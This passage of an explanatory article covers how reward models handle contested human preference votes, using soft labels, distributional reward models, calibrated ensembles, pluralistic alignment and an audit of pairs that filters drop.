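Finally, developers can release the individual votes, which lets other researchers undo a filter or try a different one. NVIDIA first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later added each annotator's ratings. Xu and colleagues want developers to release individual votes routinely, along with information about who the annotators are. Major developers virtually stopped reporting that information after 2022, but a 60/40 split describes only the people who voted and means little without it. Developers would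 also need to protect annotators' privacy, because a file that links one person's votes on assisted dying, abortion and religion could reveal who she is.

### Soft labels

Once a developer has several votes on a pair, the simplest way to use them is a soft label, which records the vote share p in place of a winner. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(d))

where d is the score gap and σ(d) is the probability that the model gives answer A. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so training stops pushing the scores apart once the model's probability equals the vote share.

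Entering each vote as a separate example gives the same loss on average, but *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) finds that the two methods differ in noise. Single votes pull the scores in opposite directions, with a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 60/40 pair and about 0.05 for a 95/5 pair. A developer with one vote per pair therefore needs more data on contested questions.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers trained on majority labels with ones trained on soft labels. They used three datasets, which were texts that people had rated for politeness, images that are hard to categorize, and ChaosNLI. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the predictions and the annotators' votes by 16% on the politeness ratings, 32% on the images and 13% on ChaosNLI. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its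 table implies about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the other two datasets.

The classifiers also became only modestly better at being uncertain where people were divided. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between model and annotator uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Soft labels give a model the right target for each training item, but they don't guarantee that it will recognize a new question as contested.

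There is little evidence from more value-laden material. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had annotators look for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unstated. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the most disputed kind, compared with 60.8% for a model trained without them. Majority voting had tended to label these cases as containing no enthymeme. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole improvement.

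A developer who can't afford several votes per comparison can ask one annotator for a probability, an option that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes. But one torn annotator who answers 60% produces the same label as five convinced annotators who split three to two. Even with several votes, soft labels can only bring a Bradley–Terry model's two scores closer together, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, so the model still represents two opposed camps the same way as mild indifference.

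### Reward models that output a distribution

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores. They wanted to account for "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count doesn't directly account for how strongly people feel. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less, even though a few users badly need to know about it.

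In the first version of their method, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. When annotators prefer A, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve. The second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores, so it can also represent two separate camps.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from variation in how the same answer might score. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value reflected the conflict between the two criteria,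 even though the model was trained without labels showing which half a pair came from.

A developer can use the predicted spread to avoid answers that might score very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of them. The version with a fixed list of scores did so on 32%, but on only 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted score distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness pairs was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

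On assisted dying, the same rule would favor whichever answer its strongest critics object to least, which might well be a vague one. Giving the most opposed people a near-veto makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it is much harder to defend for advice to a daughter.

A list of winners can't fix the scale of these distributions, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two thresholds per answer can. Suppose a developer asks people whether an answer is acceptable (a score of at least 0) and whether it is good (at least 1). If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two shares of "yes", then

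s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = s × z₁

If 84% of raters find the answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean score and standard deviation are both about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2, which indicates a much more divisive answer. This method requires asking two more questions about each answer.

### Ensembles that vote like the annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several. Each member votes for the answer it scores higher, and members can have different weights. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if its votes split as the annotators' votes do, so on the assisted-dying pair, members with 60% of the total weight should favor A. In practice some error is unavoidable, so the criterion sets a limit ε:

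average over pairs of (ensemble's share for A − annotators' share for A)² ≤ ε

Their main theorem is that an ensemble of about 1/(4ε) members can always meet this limit. They prove it by picking k annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and letting each one's preferences define a member. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since random ensembles achieve this on average, at least one must do as well or better. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 members are enough, however large the population.

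The theorem doesn't give a way to find the ensemble, because nobody can observe an annotator's preferences over every possible answer. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They therefore use a shortcut, training the first member on the vote shares and each later member on the remaining error, and adjusting the weights as they go.

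On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and a dataset with votes from AI models, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than any single reward model that only names a winner could achieve. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, always predicting 50% would also beat any such model. On a 60/40 pair, for example, naming the majority's choice gives a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, while predicting 50% gives 0.01. Across a whole dataset, always predicting 50% has the lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%, and it was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels would have been a fairer comparison because it also gives probabilities.

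An ensemble has an advantage over a single model because each member takes a consistent position. One member could strongly favor the father's right to choose while another strongly favors caution, and a developer could train a separate language model on each. Doing so multiplies the cost of training and still loses ties. Halpern and colleagues excluded the tie votes from MultiPref and assume that no member ever scores two answers equally.

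They also show that a developer can remove the members that disagree most with the population and keep much of the calibration. This might remove a cruel view, but it would remove a thoughtful dissenting view just as readily, because the test measures only how unusual a member's preferences are.

### What a model should do with a contested question

Even a well-calibrated reward model does not determine what the language model should tell the daughter. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a range of values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) explains what evidence would show that a model had achieved each one.

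| Form of pluralism | What the daughter gets | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: present the range of reasonable answers | One answer that explains the case for helping her father and the case for waiting | The answer includes the views that people hold and adds no unsupported ones |
| Steerable: adapt to a stated perspective | Advice from the perspective she names, such as her church's | The advice matches what people with that perspective believe |
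| Distributional: match a population | Answer A in 60% of conversations and answer B in 40% | The frequencies match the votes |

Distributional pluralism is the closest match to vote-share calibration, and it is useful for simulating a survey. It would also prevent a million people from all hearing the same advice, but each would get advice chosen at random, with no sign that the next person might hear the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

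Steerable pluralism suits someone who already knows which perspective she wants, though the model may give her a stereotype of it. For a daughter who doesn't know what to think, the Overton form seems best. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide which answers meet that standard, and deciding badly creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although current models' estimates of how opinion is divided are often quite inaccurate.

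Keeping the contested votes isn't enough to produce an Overton answer. Answers A and B each take a side, so learning to score them equally doesn't teach a model to explain both. As Wu and Bodhwani note, people can't choose a view that is missing from the options. A developer would have to add an answer C that presents both cases and see how people rate it against A and B. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give answers of this kind.

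Such training could make a model hedge on everything, which is also a calibration failure. If 95% of people reject an answer that helps a man forge his aunt's will, a model that predicts a 50/50 split is off by 45 points. It would be equally far off if it predicted that everyone would agree with the majority on a question that divides people 55/45. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist that a model should preserve agreement as well as disagreement. Hedging can also fail users like the daughter, who needs help with a decision. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer is often the safer choice on highly contested issues, but they warn that relying too much on refusals makes a model less useful.

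The objection is right, but it supports keeping contested pairs. To learn when to hedge, a model needs examples of both settled and open questions, and an agreement filter removes many of the open ones. A developer who responds to the resulting overconfidence with a general instruction to be balanced gets a model that hedges on settled questions too.

### An audit of dropped pairs

Developers can check fairly easily whether their filter removes moral questions more often than others. For example, a filter that drops 3,000 of 10,000 pairs does so if 12% of the dropped pairs and 4% of the kept ones are moral.

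| | Dropped | Kept | Total | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs | 360 | 280 | 640 | 56% |
| Other pairs | 2,640 | 6,720 | 9,360 | 28% |
| All pairs | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

The filter removed more than half of the moral pairs, twice the rate for other pairs, and cut the moral share of the data from 6.4% to 4%. Someone who read only the discarded pairs might conclude that the filter was harmless, because 88% of them had nothing to do with morality.

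The developer can estimate this without reading all 10,000 pairs by drawing 500 dropped pairs and 500 kept pairs at random and scaling the counts up to the full dataset. If the samples contain 60 and 20 moral pairs, as expected here, the estimated loss of moral pairs is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 68%. For other pairs, the interval is only 27% to 29%. The samples are therefore large enough to show that moral pairs are lost at a higher rate, but not to measure the difference exactly.

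The people who tag the pairs should see them in mixed order, without knowing the votes or which pairs the filter dropped. Otherwise they may call a pair moral because it divided people. Two people should tag each pair independently, since even a low error rate matters when moral pairs are rare. If they wrongly tag 2% of non-moral pairs as moral, the apparent loss of moral pairs falls from 56% to 50%.

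They should also record whether the two answers give different moral advice, since dropping a pair whose answers agree loses no moral disagreement. The developer can then send a sample of the dropped pairs whose advice differs to new annotators, giving them separate tie options and repeating some pairs, to find out how many were errors and how many reflect real division or doubt. This takes more annotators than one might expect. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for separate groups of raters working on separate batches.

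A useful report would give the filtering rule, the number of votes per pair, and the table above with its margins of error. It should also break down the dropped comparisons by reason, because a developer may want to keep a rule that removes careless annotators but change one that removes split votes.

The developer should set the test pairs aside before applying any filter, and keep every vote on them, including ties. A filtered test set can make an overconfident model look better than an accurate one. In this example, a random test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 64 moral pairs, 36 of which the filter would have dropped. If the developer filtered first, the test set would contain about 40 moral pairs, none from the group the filter removed. Even 64 is too few for a reliable result on moral pairs alone, so it would be worth adding more, chosen by their prompts and answers before anyone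 votes, and reporting their results separately.
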